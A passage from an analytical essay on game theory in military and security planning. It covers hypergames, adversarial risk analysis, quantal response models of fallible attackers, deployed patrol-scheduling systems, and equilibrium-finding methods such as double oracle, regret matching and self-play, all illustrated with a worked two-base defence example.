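The French game contained only the four cells at the top left. There, attacking in the north dominates attacking the Maginot Line, and France's best response is to move north. This pair of choices is a saddle point, so a French staff that checked its plan by every method in Haywood's paper would have approved it. Germany's game included every cell in the table. It attacked through the Ardennes while the French moved north, and got its best outcome.

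The full table also has a saddle point, but it is not the historical result. If both sides had known all the options, Germany would have attacked in the north and France would have held a force ready for the Ardennes, which gives Germany only 3. An attack through the Ardennes is a good choice against only one of France's three plans, the move north, so the Germans needed to know or guess what the French would do. Bennett and Dando assumed that they had intelligence of the French plan. Trencsenyi tested this with a program that searches for beliefs under which each side's choice belongs to an equilibrium of its own game. It found one set that explains the German attack, in which Germany expects France to move north and considers no other plan.

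That result partly reflects the program's restriction to pure strategies. If the Germans had thought that France might either reinforce the Maginot Line or move north, the game as they saw it would have had no saddle point, and their optimal mixed strategy would have included an attack through the Ardennes. They could therefore have chosen the Ardennes without intelligence about which option France had picked, but they would still have had to believe that France had no force ready to counter-attack.

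Without common knowledge of the game, a player can be surprised by an outcome that it did not know was possible. A player in an ordinary game can still guess wrongly, as Blue does when its draw sends the battery to the wrong base, but it knew that this could happen and had allowed for it. In the French table, moving north held Germany to at most 3, but Germany got 5 because it chose an option that the French had not listed.

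*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes how analysts classify such games by level. In a first-level hypergame, the sides have different games in mind and neither realises it. At the second level, at least one side knows that the games differ, as the Germans did in 1940. The third level adds what one side thinks the other believes about the first side's view. Brumley's example of a third-level hypergame is the Normandy landings, taken from an analysis by Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel. The Germans expected the Allies to land at Calais, and also thought they had convinced the Allies that German forces were defending Normandy. Both sides knew the two possible landing places, so the Germans were wrong about the Allies' aims and beliefs but not about their options. With two players, the number of separate games doubles at each level, from two at the first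 to eight in this model.

A side can also hold a false view of the game for a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that if each side does what the other expects, neither has a reason to revise its view, even when both are mistaken. If Germany had attacked in the north, the French would have taken this as proof that they understood the game. Blue has the same problem if it covers A with probability 5/13. Red strikes B whether it values A at 4 or 5, so Blue could not learn from a year of raids which value is right.

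Hypergames are easier to use for explaining past events than for predicting new ones. Trencsenyi's program also looked for beliefs that would make two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, given four possible social attitudes, and found 16 combinations. The same freedom to choose beliefs that fit a known outcome weakened Lehmann's reading of Austerlitz. In Fraser and Hipel's model of the 1940 campaign, which Brumley reproduces, the attack through the Ardennes is stable whether France moves north or defends the Maginot Line, so the model does not single out France's actual choice.

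According to Brumley, Bennett objected to Harsanyi's approach because real players are not Bayesian and do not work out probabilities for their opponents' preferences. This is plausible, but a staff that ranks the Ardennes last has at least considered an attack there. The French may have thought such an attack very unlikely, in which case a Bayesian game with a small prior describes their mistake as well as a hypergame does. The reconstructed table does not explain that mistake, because in it preparing for the Ardennes is as good as moving north against the other two attacks and far better against an attack through the Ardennes. Under that table, even a 1% chance of an Ardennes attack should have changed the French plan. In reality, troops held back for the Ardennes would have been missing from Belgium, and a table that included this drawback would make the French decision easier to understand.

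### Forecasting Red's choice

Staffs can't list an option they have not imagined, but they can be more honest about the ones they have. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, advises only Blue and uses only Blue's beliefs. Its aim is a probability for each of Red's possible actions. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the procedure, which for the two bases comes to this:

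1. Write down Red's decision as Red would see it, with its options, its values and what it will know about Blue.
2. Give a probability distribution to everything in that problem that Blue does not know.
3. Draw one set of values at random and find Red's best choice. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Use the share of draws in which Red chooses each action as the forecast, and pick the plan with the best average result.

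This forecast changes with Blue's plan, unlike an estimate based on past raids. Suppose Blue commits to a schedule that Red can learn, and Blue's officers think Red's value for A is 4 with probability 60%, 5 with probability 35% and 9 with probability 5%. If Blue covers A one third of the time, the forecast chance of a strike on A is 40%. If Blue covers A 5/13 of the time, the chance falls to 5%. Blue's average loss is 3.87 with the first schedule and 2.50 with the second.

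Banks and colleagues show that in games like this, where Red sees Blue's decision before choosing, adversarial risk analysis and a Bayesian game give the same answer. Each random draw of Red's values corresponds to one of Harsanyi's types. Red can see what Blue has done and does not need to guess Blue's beliefs, so it does not matter whether the two sides share a prior. The only remaining difference is practical: adversarial risk analysis gives the staff a way to build the list of types and their probabilities. Researchers have applied it to choosing convoy routes under threat of ambush and to protecting a ship from pirates.

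When the two sides choose at the same time, the methods can give different answers, and game theorists object to doing without equilibrium. The dispute goes back to 1982, when Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player needs only its own probabilities for the opponent's moves, not an equilibrium. Harsanyi answered that this ignores valuable information, since the opponent is also rational and is reasoning about a rational player. Kadane and Larkey replied that whether a particular opponent reasons this way is a question of fact, and Blue may have evidence either way. Roger Myerson objected that their approach is circular, because Blue must imagine Red's reasoning to forecast its move, but Red cannot decide until it has forecast Blue's move.

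Banks and colleagues end the circular reasoning at the point where Blue runs out of information. Blue models what Red thinks about Blue, and perhaps what Red thinks Blue thinks about Red, then assigns a uniform probability distribution to the remaining unknowns. The researchers cite experiments in which people seldom reason more than two steps ahead. Blue can also assign probabilities to several accounts of how Red decides, including the possibility that Red makes mistakes or follows a habit.

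The two-base example shows how much the result then depends on the last guess. Suppose Blue hides its battery and has no idea how likely Red thinks it is that the battery is at A. Blue therefore treats every estimate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With the same forecast of Red's values, Blue expects Red to strike A about 36% of the time. This is just below 37.5%, the point above which Blue should defend A, so Blue should put the battery at B, for an average loss of 3.61. If Blue were sure that Red valued A at 5, the expected chance of a strike on A would rise to 38.5%, and Blue should put the battery at A.

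Blue's advantage over the zero-sum mixture is only 0.14 here, and a Red that could reproduce the calculation would strike A and gain 10 by Blue's reckoning. The method also gives Blue no reason to randomise, because one base always has the better average unless the two tie exactly. Its supporters can fairly answer that Blue should include a Red able to reproduce the calculation in its forecast, but as Blue gives that Red more weight, its advantage disappears and the zero-sum mixture becomes the safer choice. The forecast is most useful when Blue has real evidence about how Red thinks.

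Banks and colleagues criticise game theory in turn, partly because planning against the worst attack is expensive, but they concede that none of their criticisms is decisive and that their own method takes significant effort. They also cite the result that their method never recommends a dominated plan if Blue gives every enemy action some probability, however small. In 1940, a French staff using the reconstructed table would therefore have rejected the move north as soon as it admitted that the Ardennes attack was possible.

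### Planning for a range of Red payoffs

Blue can state a range for Red's values instead of forecasting them, and choose the schedule with the smallest worst-case loss within that range. Brown and Cox's robust optimisation did this with probabilities of attack. If Red values B at 8 and A at no more than h, Blue should cover A with probability h/(h + 8), which is just enough to keep Red at B. Blue's loss is then 6h/(h + 8). Once h passes 13.3, this exceeds the zero-sum mixture's loss of 3.75, and Blue should use that mixture instead.

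The table compares the schedules, again with ties going to B. The last column uses the forecast of 60%, 35% and 5%.

| How often Blue covers A | Loss if Red values A at 4 | Loss if Red values A at 5 | Loss if Red values A at 9 | Average under the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.87 |
| 38.5% | 2.31 | 2.31 | 6.15 | 2.50 |
| 52.9% | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

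Adversarial risk analysis selects 38.5%, which leaves a 5% chance of losing 6.15. Robust planning selects 52.9%, which raises the overall average loss by 0.68 but limits the average loss against each of the three values to at most 3.18. The two methods would give the same answer if the chance of the highest value were above about 23%. Blue therefore needs to defend only the claim that the true chance is well below 23%, not that it is exactly 5%.

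Robust planning is weak in one respect, because the plan depends on the extreme values in the range. If an officer adds 9 to the list of Red's possible values for A because nobody can rule it out, Blue's coverage of A rises from 38.5% to 52.9%, however unlikely that value is. Uncertainty about B matters too, because Red's choice depends only on the ratio of the two values. If Red values A at 4 to 5 and B at 6 to 8, Blue should plan for the pair 5 and 6. It then covers A about 45% of the time and loses 2.73, which is still more than one point below the zero-sum cap.

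## Opponents who do not choose the best option

The schedules for the two-base problem now allow for doubt about what Red values, but most of them still assume that Red works out which base offers more and strikes it. Analysts who call an opponent irrational may mean any of three things:

- Red has unfamiliar aims, which Blue's staff can handle by correcting Red's payoffs.
- Red makes mistakes. It wants the better target but misjudges the odds, runs out of time or follows a habit, so its best response no longer predicts what it does.
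- Red is an organisation whose parts want different things. No single set of payoffs may describe its choices.

### A formula for mistakes

A quantal response model assumes that Red picks better options more often, but not always, and that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If Uᵢ is Red's average gain from option i, and Red has n options, it chooses option i with probability

e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + … + e^(λUₙ)).

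The number λ measures how sensitive Red is to differences between its options. If λ is 0, Red chooses at random. If λ is 1, Red is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as it is to choose one worth one point less. As λ grows, Red's choice approaches its best response. The size of λ depends on the payoff units, so if the staff doubles all of Red's payoffs, it has to halve λ to predict the same behaviour.

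When Red values A at 4 and B at 8, and Blue covers A with probability p, B is 8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4 points better for Red. It therefore strikes A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(12p − 4))).

Blue's best commitment against a perfect optimiser was to cover A one third of the time, for an average loss of 2. At that coverage the two bases are equally good for Red, so a noisy Red strikes each half the time, whatever the value of λ. Blue then loses an average of (0.5 × 6.67) + (0.5 × 2) = 4.33, more than the 3.75 it can guarantee with the zero-sum mixture. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general. An attacker who follows the formula splits exact ties evenly, however small its errors are, whereas in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

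Blue needs a larger margin against a Red that does not always choose the best option than against a perfect optimiser. If Blue covers A 35% of the time, B is only 0.2 points better for Red, and a Red with λ = 1 still strikes A 45% of the time. Blue would have to cover A about 52% of the time to make B 2.2 points better, enough for this Red to choose B nine times out of ten. But covering A more leaves B exposed more often. Blue does best against this Red by covering A about 48% of the time. Red then strikes A on 15% of its raids, and Blue loses 3.22 on average.

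| How often Blue covers A | Loss if Red chooses at random (λ = 0) | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if Red always chooses best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2, if ties go to B |
| 35% | 4.30 | 4.08 | 2.10 |
| 48% | 4.04 | 3.22 | 2.88 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Covering A 48% of the time instead of 35% leaves Blue 0.78 worse off if Red is a perfect optimiser and 0.86 better off if λ is 1. Blue should therefore allow for Red's mistakes if it thinks they are about as likely as not.

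A Red that makes more mistakes can do more damage. If Blue knows λ and chooses its best schedule for each value, it loses close to 2 against a near-perfect Red. Against a Red that strikes at random, Blue does best by keeping the battery at A and loses 3. Between these extremes, its loss rises to 3.75 when λ is about 0.15. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of a computer network, where a moderately confused attacker did the most damage.

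### Experiments with human attackers

Several experiments have tested whether people attack as the perfect-rationality models predict. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles International Airport. The players saw different amounts of the defender's schedule, and the experiment compared six ways of planning the defence. A version of COBRA did best. It guards against attackers choosing any option that is nearly as good as their best one, and it assumes that people who have seen only part of a schedule shift their estimates towards equal coverage of every target. DOBSS, which assumes perfectly rational attackers, sometimes did worse than simple baselines such as maximin.

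Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) ran a larger online experiment in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. Three guards protected eight gates, which stood for the airport's eight terminals. For each gate, players saw the chance that it was guarded, their reward for opening it if it was unguarded and their penalty if it was guarded. They then chose one gate to open. The main experiment had 70 games, with ten defences for each of seven sets of payoffs, and at least 80 people played each game. Players received 50 cents for taking part, plus or minus one cent per point.

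On average, 67% of the players did not choose the gate with the highest expected value. Counting only statistically significant differences, defences planned with quantal response outperformed maximin in all seven sets of payoffs, DOBSS in six and COBRA in five. They also outperformed defences based on prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. Maximin generally had the best worst-case result, but its average result suffered because it did not account for which gates people preferred.

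One game shows why a sharp cut-off between plausible and implausible attacks is risky. One gate offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, so COBRA almost never guarded it. About 10% of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded.

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues introduced the MATCH method in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose from any mistake by the attacker, without needing a model of how people make mistakes. They tested it with 363 people, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings. MATCH did at least as well as quantal response in more than 90% of the settings, even though they had tuned λ for the quantal response defence and had not tuned MATCH's own parameter.

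Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied with a better model of the attacker. They kept the quantal response formula but replaced each target's expected value with a simple score:

−9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the penalty is a negative number. They estimated the weights from 33 people's choices. Under this score, a gate loses as much appeal from an extra ten percentage points of coverage as from a cut of 2.7 points in its reward, whatever the size of the reward. This makes no sense as a calculation of average gains, but it describes people better. In a separate set of 100 payoff structures, its predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found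 that this kind of model clearly outperformed the ordinary one, in experiments about opportunistic crime.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, 547 people played a total of 11,102 games. The table compares defences based on the new score with MATCH over 22 payoff structures.

| Attackers and targets | New score significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
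| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, re-estimated weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers picked these 22 structures from 1,000 partly because the competing methods recommended different defences in them, so the advantage would probably be smaller in a typical game. An improved version of MATCH that used the same score also narrowed the gap to five wins against three. The experiments give strong evidence that a defender should allow for attackers' mistakes, but weaker evidence about which method is best.

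For the two bases, allowing for mistakes at all matters more than which model is used. If Red followed the new score with the original weights, Blue should cover A about 52% of the time and would lose 3.34, compared with 3.47 if Blue kept to 48%.

### Patrol systems in Los Angeles and Boston

Security agencies began using Stackelberg schedules before most of these experiments. Two of the systems they use, ARMOR and IRIS, assume that attackers always choose their best option. ARMOR has planned security at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. It randomises dog patrols and, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, police checkpoints on the six roads into the airport. The U.S. Federal Air Marshal Service has used IRIS since October 2009 to assign marshals to flights.

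PROTECT, which the U.S. Coast Guard began using in the port of Boston in April 2011, was the first deployed system to use quantal response. It tells boat crews when to start a patrol, which areas to visit and what to do in each. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) reports that contracted risk analysts valued the targets by possible deaths and economic damage. For simplicity, the system's developers assumed a zero-sum game, although earlier systems had allowed for an attacker who might welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

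The team had to choose λ without a record of how terrorists pick targets in Boston. With the port's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always chose the best target. Coast Guard specialists advised considering a broad range of values. The team settled on 1.5 because the schedule computed with that value did best on average against simulated attackers with values from 0.5 to 4.

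The maximin schedule is best against a perfect attacker in a zero-sum game. PROTECT gives up some of the maximin guarantee in exchange for a better average result against an attacker who makes mistakes. In simulations, its schedule did better than the maximin schedule throughout the range of λ that the team considered plausible, and its advantage grew when crews did not carry out the schedule exactly. But the simulated attackers followed the same formula that PROTECT uses to plan, so these results could not show what would happen if the formula was wrong.

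Rahman and colleagues tested that possibility for a defender placing decoys on a 16-node computer network. They planned for λ = 2 and then simulated 18 attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. The quantal response plan did better than the perfect-rationality plan against 12 attackers, about equally well against two, and slightly worse against four that usually or always went for a single predictable target. When they varied only λ, the quantal response plan did better in every comparison, but by an average of only 0.19 points on a loss of about 77. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175% from a separate set of tests, which are hard to reconcile with such a small difference. Ties added much more to the loss under another scoring of the same network, where the perfect-rationality plan lost about 80 points instead of the predicted 63.

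The Coast Guard also evaluated PROTECT in use, with three kinds of evidence:

- Patrol records from before PROTECT showed a weekly pattern, with few patrols on one day and many on another, and crews did not visit the most valuable areas consistently. Afterwards the quiet day disappeared, and crews visited those areas more regularly.
- A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that the patrols deterred attackers more than before.
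- Crews reported illicit activity in the port, where they had documented none before, and port businesses said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. The Coast Guard had not added boats or crews.

The patrol records are the strongest evidence here because they show directly that the schedules became harder to predict. The deterrence rating is weaker because the team that gave it had also improved the guidance to boat crews. The team was therefore partly judging its own work, and nobody can separate the effect of the guidance from that of the software. The increase in reports of illicit activity could mean that crews were finding more, looking harder or writing more down.

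The Coast Guard judged the Boston trial a success, and Li and colleagues list New York and Los Angeles as later users. The planners had chosen Boston partly for its relatively simple geography, according to Defense Media Network, so the trial's results may not carry over to a more complicated port.

### What a quiet port cannot show

None of these evaluations measured whether PROTECT prevents terrorist attacks, and data from a single port could hardly show this. Suppose a port would normally suffer one attack every 50 years, and a new patrol system might halve that rate. Ten years without an attack would be 82% likely if the system did nothing and 90% likely if it worked. Someone who initially thought the system had a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate to only about 52.5% after ten years without an attack.

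If 100 similar ports used the system for ten years, analysts could compare about ten attacks with the roughly 20 expected without it, which might be enough to detect the difference. They would also need data from similar ports without the system, because the threat could have changed over the same period. They would have to count attacks elsewhere, since an attacker who avoids a well-patrolled port may pick another.

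Blue also learns little about how Red makes mistakes when attacks are rare. Suppose Blue covers A 48% of the time and Red strikes B in five raids out of five. A perfect optimiser would always do this, a Red with λ = 1 would do it about 45% of the time, and one with λ = 0.5 about 18% of the time. Blue can probably rule out a Red that chooses at random, but not much else. An experimenter, by contrast, can ask 80 people to choose from the same options on the same day.

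### Using a prediction without depending on it

Blue can lose heavily if it plans around a mistake that Red does not make. Suppose Blue believes that Red shifts its estimate of the coverage of A 15% of the way towards one half, the amount used in COBRA for four of the payoff sets in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If Blue covers A 31% of the time, Red estimates the coverage at about 34% and strikes B, and Blue loses 1.86. Blue would lose 2.1 if it covered A 35% of the time. But if Red estimates the odds correctly, it strikes A when the coverage is 31%, and Blue loses 6.9. The lower coverage is worth choosing only if Blue is more than 95% sure that Red makes this mistake.

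MATCH deals with this risk by comparing what a mistake costs each side. Blue sets a number β, and its plan must ensure that a mistake by Red never costs Blue more than β times what it costs Red. If Red's best target is B and it mistakenly strikes A, Red gives up 12p − 4, and Blue loses an extra 10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p. Blue's plan must therefore satisfy

10 − 16p ≤ β(12p − 4), which means p ≥ (10 + 4β) / (16 + 12β).

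With β = 0, Blue covers A 62.5% of the time, which is its maximin mixture. With β = 1, it covers A half the time, and a mistaken strike on A lowers each side's payoff by 2 points. As β grows, Blue's coverage of A falls towards the Stackelberg figure of one third. Blue does not have to estimate λ, but it still needs to know Red's payoffs and choose β.

Blue can also set a limit on its average loss and then do as well as it can against the Red it expects. If Blue can't accept an average loss above 4.5, it has to cover A at least 55% of the time.

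| Blue's method | How often Blue covers A | Loss if Red strikes B | Loss if Red strikes A | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for λ = 1 | 48% | 2.88 | 5.20 | 3.22 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | 50% | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.24 |
| Limit of 4.5 | 55% | 3.30 | 4.50 | 3.38 |
| Maximin | 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In this game, Blue gives up little for its first gains in safety. Moving from 48% to 55% leaves Blue 0.16 worse off if its prediction is right, but reduces its worst average loss by 0.7. Moving on to 62.5% leaves Blue another 0.37 worse off if the prediction is right and reduces the worst average loss by a further 0.75. Blue's staff can show a commander this table and ask how much Blue should give up for protection.

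If Red values A more than Blue thinks, it may strike A deliberately and cause the worst case. Blue should therefore allow for uncertainty about Red's payoffs as well as for Red's mistakes.

### When Red is not a single decision-maker

Game models treat each side as one player with one set of preferences. But governments and armed forces consist of services, ministries and commanders who may disagree, as Hitler and von Kluge did over the attack at Avranches. As a result, an organisation can behave inconsistently even if everyone in it is consistent and makes no mistakes.

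Suppose three members of a Red council rank striking A, striking B and staying at home.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | Strike A | Strike B | Stay at home |
| Army | Strike B | Stay at home | Strike A |
| Foreign ministry | Stay at home | Strike A | Strike B |

In Red's council, majorities prefer striking A to striking B, striking B to staying at home, and staying at home to striking A. No set of payoffs can reproduce these preferences. If the council first chooses between the two targets and then votes on whether to go ahead, Red stays at home. If it first chooses between striking B and staying at home, and then compares the winner with striking A, Red strikes A. An intelligence officer would therefore learn more from the order of the votes than from a better estimate of what Red values.

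Averaging the members' payoffs can also mislead Blue. Suppose Red's air force values A at 10 and B at 6, its army values them at 4 and 8, and each service picks the target for half of the raids. Both bases have an average value of 7, so a staff that uses averages expects Red to strike B whenever Blue covers A more than half the time. If Blue covers A 51% of the time, the staff expects Blue to lose 3.06. But the air force still prefers A at that coverage, so Blue loses 3.98 on average.

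Blue does better if it treats the two services as separate types, as in a Bayesian game. If the air force controls fewer than 37.5% of the raids, Blue should cover A slightly more than one third of the time and accept that the air force will strike A. Otherwise Blue should cover A slightly more than 62.5% of the time, which leads both services to strike B. This works only if one service controls each raid. If the services bargain and send half their aircraft to each base, Red is using an option that is not in Blue's table.

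Blue can also mistake a divided Red for one that chooses at random. If Blue covers A half the time, these two services strike each base equally often, just as a random Red would. The best defence against random strikes is to keep the battery at A every night, for an average loss of 3. But both services would respond by striking B, and Blue would lose 6 in every raid. Before committing the battery to A, Blue could change its coverage slightly and see whether Red's choices change, although it would need many raids to be sure.

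### From paid volunteers to military staffs

Most of the attackers in these experiments were online workers who played for small sums. The most direct comparison with professionals comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who gave the same eight-target games to 27 current or former members of an elite unit of Israel's intelligence corps. The experts chose somewhat better. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, and their average payoff was higher in 34 of 44 games, though the difference was significant in only nine. They were still far from perfect, and defences that allowed for mistakes did better than DOBSS against them in all 22 payoff structures, significantly so in 19.

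If both estimates of λ applied to the two-base problem, Blue should cover A about 49% of the time against the online workers and 48% against the experts, so the difference between the groups would hardly affect the plan.

The gap between an intelligence expert in an online game and a military staff planning a raid could be much larger. The experts worked alone and could read each target's coverage from the screen. A staff has to estimate coverage from reconnaissance that may be incomplete or deliberately misleading, which adds sources of error. But it may have weeks to plan, colleagues to check its work and software to prevent arithmetic errors. It may also have to reconcile the wishes of several commanders. These differences could raise or lower λ, and the formula may not capture disputes between commanders at all.

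Newer research does not necessarily help answer this question. Rahman and colleagues' 2026 results come entirely from simulated attackers, although one co-author works at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A more useful experiment would give experienced staffs several days, imperfect reconnaissance and their own planning tools, then compare their choices with those of individual officers and volunteers facing the same targets.

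Yang and colleagues accept that laboratory conditions and players differ from real ones. They suggest that a cautious defender could start with settings close to the standard equilibrium and adjust them as evidence arrives. This approach suits a patrol that meets smugglers every week better than a defence against a raid that may happen once. Blue has little chance to adjust to a single raid, so it needs a schedule that works reasonably well against many kinds of Red. Covering A half the time is a good candidate in the two-base problem, because for any λ between 0.5 and 2 it loses at most about 0.2 more than the best schedule.

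## Computing large games and using the answers

Blue can solve the two-base problem on paper because its table has only four cells. In 1964, Dalkey explained why RAND had lost interest in larger military games. The theory had looked promising, partly because a minimax strategy was safe, but nobody found a powerful way to solve games with interesting military content. Games with both attack and defence on each side looked hopeless even with the best computers of the time. Most military games were also not zero-sum, and solving such games usually seemed to require some cooperation between the players, which did not suit war. Very little military work on the theory continued.

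Dalkey's remedy was to solve a simple game first and test its preferred strategies in more detailed models. RAND was building three models of increasing detail for nuclear war planning. STROP, the simplest, could play out one pair of strategies in a fraction of a second. In one test, a computer took two minutes to play all of the about 25,000 pairings in a 160-by-160 matrix and remove the dominated strategies. Such tests often left each side with one strategy, and never with more than six. STRIP then added times and geography to the preferred pair of strategies and reassessed the outcome. STRAP expanded the result into a detailed plan that matched weapons to targets and allowed for flight times, refuelling and losses over enemy territory.

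Dalkey treated STROP's answers as hypotheses that a detailed simulation, STRIP, might overturn by restoring something the simple game had left out. STRIP was unfinished, so he had no results from such tests. Eliminating dominated strategies will not shrink every game as much as it shrank his, and it removes nothing from the two-base problem, for example. Modern methods can avoid solving the full table in other ways.

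### The double oracle method

In the double oracle method, which *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) traces to a 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues, an oracle is a routine that finds one side's best response to a given mixture. The method has four steps:

1. Give each side one or a few strategies.
2. Solve this small game with a linear program.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
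4. If either response improves on the solution, add it to the small game and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose Blue has one battery to defend five targets: base A (worth 10), base B (6), a fuel depot (5), a radar (3) and a bridge (2). The game is zero-sum, and the full table has 25 cells. The method can start with one option for each side, covering A for Blue and striking A for the attacker.

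| Round | Blue can cover | Red can strike | Solution of the small game | Red's best response | Blue's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Blue loses 0 | Strike B, gain 6 | Cover A, lose 0 |
| 2 | A | A, B | Red strikes B, Blue loses 6 | Strike B, gain 6 | Cover B, lose 0 |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | Blue covers A 62.5% of the time and loses 3.75 | Strike the depot, gain 5 | Cover A or B, lose 3.75 |
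| 4 | A, B | A, B, depot | Red strikes the depot, Blue loses 5 | Strike the depot, gain 5 | Cover the depot, lose 0 |
| 5 | A, B, depot | A, B, depot | Blue covers A 57%, B 29% and the depot 14% of the time, and loses 4.29 | Gain 4.29 | Lose 4.29 |

In round 5 neither side can improve, so this is the solution of the full game. The linear program never handled more than nine cells, because neither the radar nor the bridge was ever a best response. The responses also bound the value of the game before the final round. After round 3, Blue knew that it was a loss between 3.75 and 5.

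The saving is trivial with five targets, but it can be very large when a side has too many strategies to list and a good response is still easy to find. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies the method to a game in which the defence chooses which parts of a map each defender can see. With two defenders and 20 locations, the defence has up to about 1.1 trillion choices.

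The double oracle method is not guaranteed to finish quickly. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game. When exact responses are too hard to find, analysts can train a program to find good ones by trial and error, but a better response may still exist even if the program doesn't find one.

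### Learning from regret

Another family of methods starts with any strategy and improves it over many rounds of simulated play. A player's regret for an option is how much better the player would have done so far by always using that option. Under a simple rule called regret matching, each player chooses among the options with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to that regret.

In the zero-sum version of the two-base problem, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. If both sides choose each base with probability 1/2 in round 1, Blue loses 4 on average. It would have lost 3 by covering A and 5 by covering B, so its regret is 1 for A and −1 for B, and it covers A in round 2. Red's regrets are the same, so it strikes A and gains nothing. It would have gained 6 by striking B, so its total regret rises to 5 for B and stays at 1 for A, and in round 3 it strikes B with probability 5/6.

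After ten rounds, Blue has covered A 47% of the time on average and Red has struck it 35% of the time. Blue's average mixture limits its loss to 5.31, and Red's average mixture guarantees Red 3.49. The gap of 1.83 equals the sum of the two sides' highest regrets per round, 0.55 for Blue and 1.28 for Red. As play continues, regret per round falls towards zero, so both guarantees approach the game's value of 3.75. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its size may take a hundred times as many rounds.

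The proof applies to the average of all the rounds, but the choice in the last round can be very poor. In round 10 of this example, Blue covers only B while Red strikes only A, so a staff that copied the last round would lose 10.

In games with many moves, counterfactual regret minimisation applies the same idea at every point where a player must choose. *StratFormer* (2026) describes running it for a million rounds on a small game with 936 such points, after which a perfect opponent could gain less than a millionth of a unit against the resulting strategy. Larger games need shortcuts. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Before each move, it solves a small part of the game, using a few hundred positions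 sampled from as many as a million. It also plays the latest strategy instead of the average, and drops some positions that could matter in theory. Obscuro still beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4.

### Stratego and self-play

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and shifts towards decisions that lead to wins. When information is hidden, its strategies can cycle without settling, as Blue's and Red's do when each answers the other's last move. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, reduce this problem by making large changes early in training, under strong limits that keep learning stable, and reducing both later. Their program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A second network estimates what the opponent's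 hidden pieces are, and the program uses these estimates to look ahead before each move.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

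These results are strong, but a program that beats people may still be far from an equilibrium. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour programs that exploit those opponents' habits but remain easy to beat in other ways. Exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could gain, is a better test, but researchers can calculate it exactly only in games much smaller than Stratego.

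Both programs also learned from a perfect copy of their game. Sokota and colleagues' simulator makes millions of moves a second, and they expect their methods to work where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. A combat simulation may be fast, but its accuracy is much harder to establish. Dalkey's scheme used the detailed simulation to check the simple game, but a program that learns inside the simulation will exploit the simulation's errors. If missiles in the simulator never run short of fuel, for example, the program may learn to fire them from too far away.

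### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

Analysts face a trade-off when a game has more than two players or payoffs that are not exactly opposed. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes the trade-off for multiplayer games as a choice between exact methods, which do not scale to large games, and scalable methods, which are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

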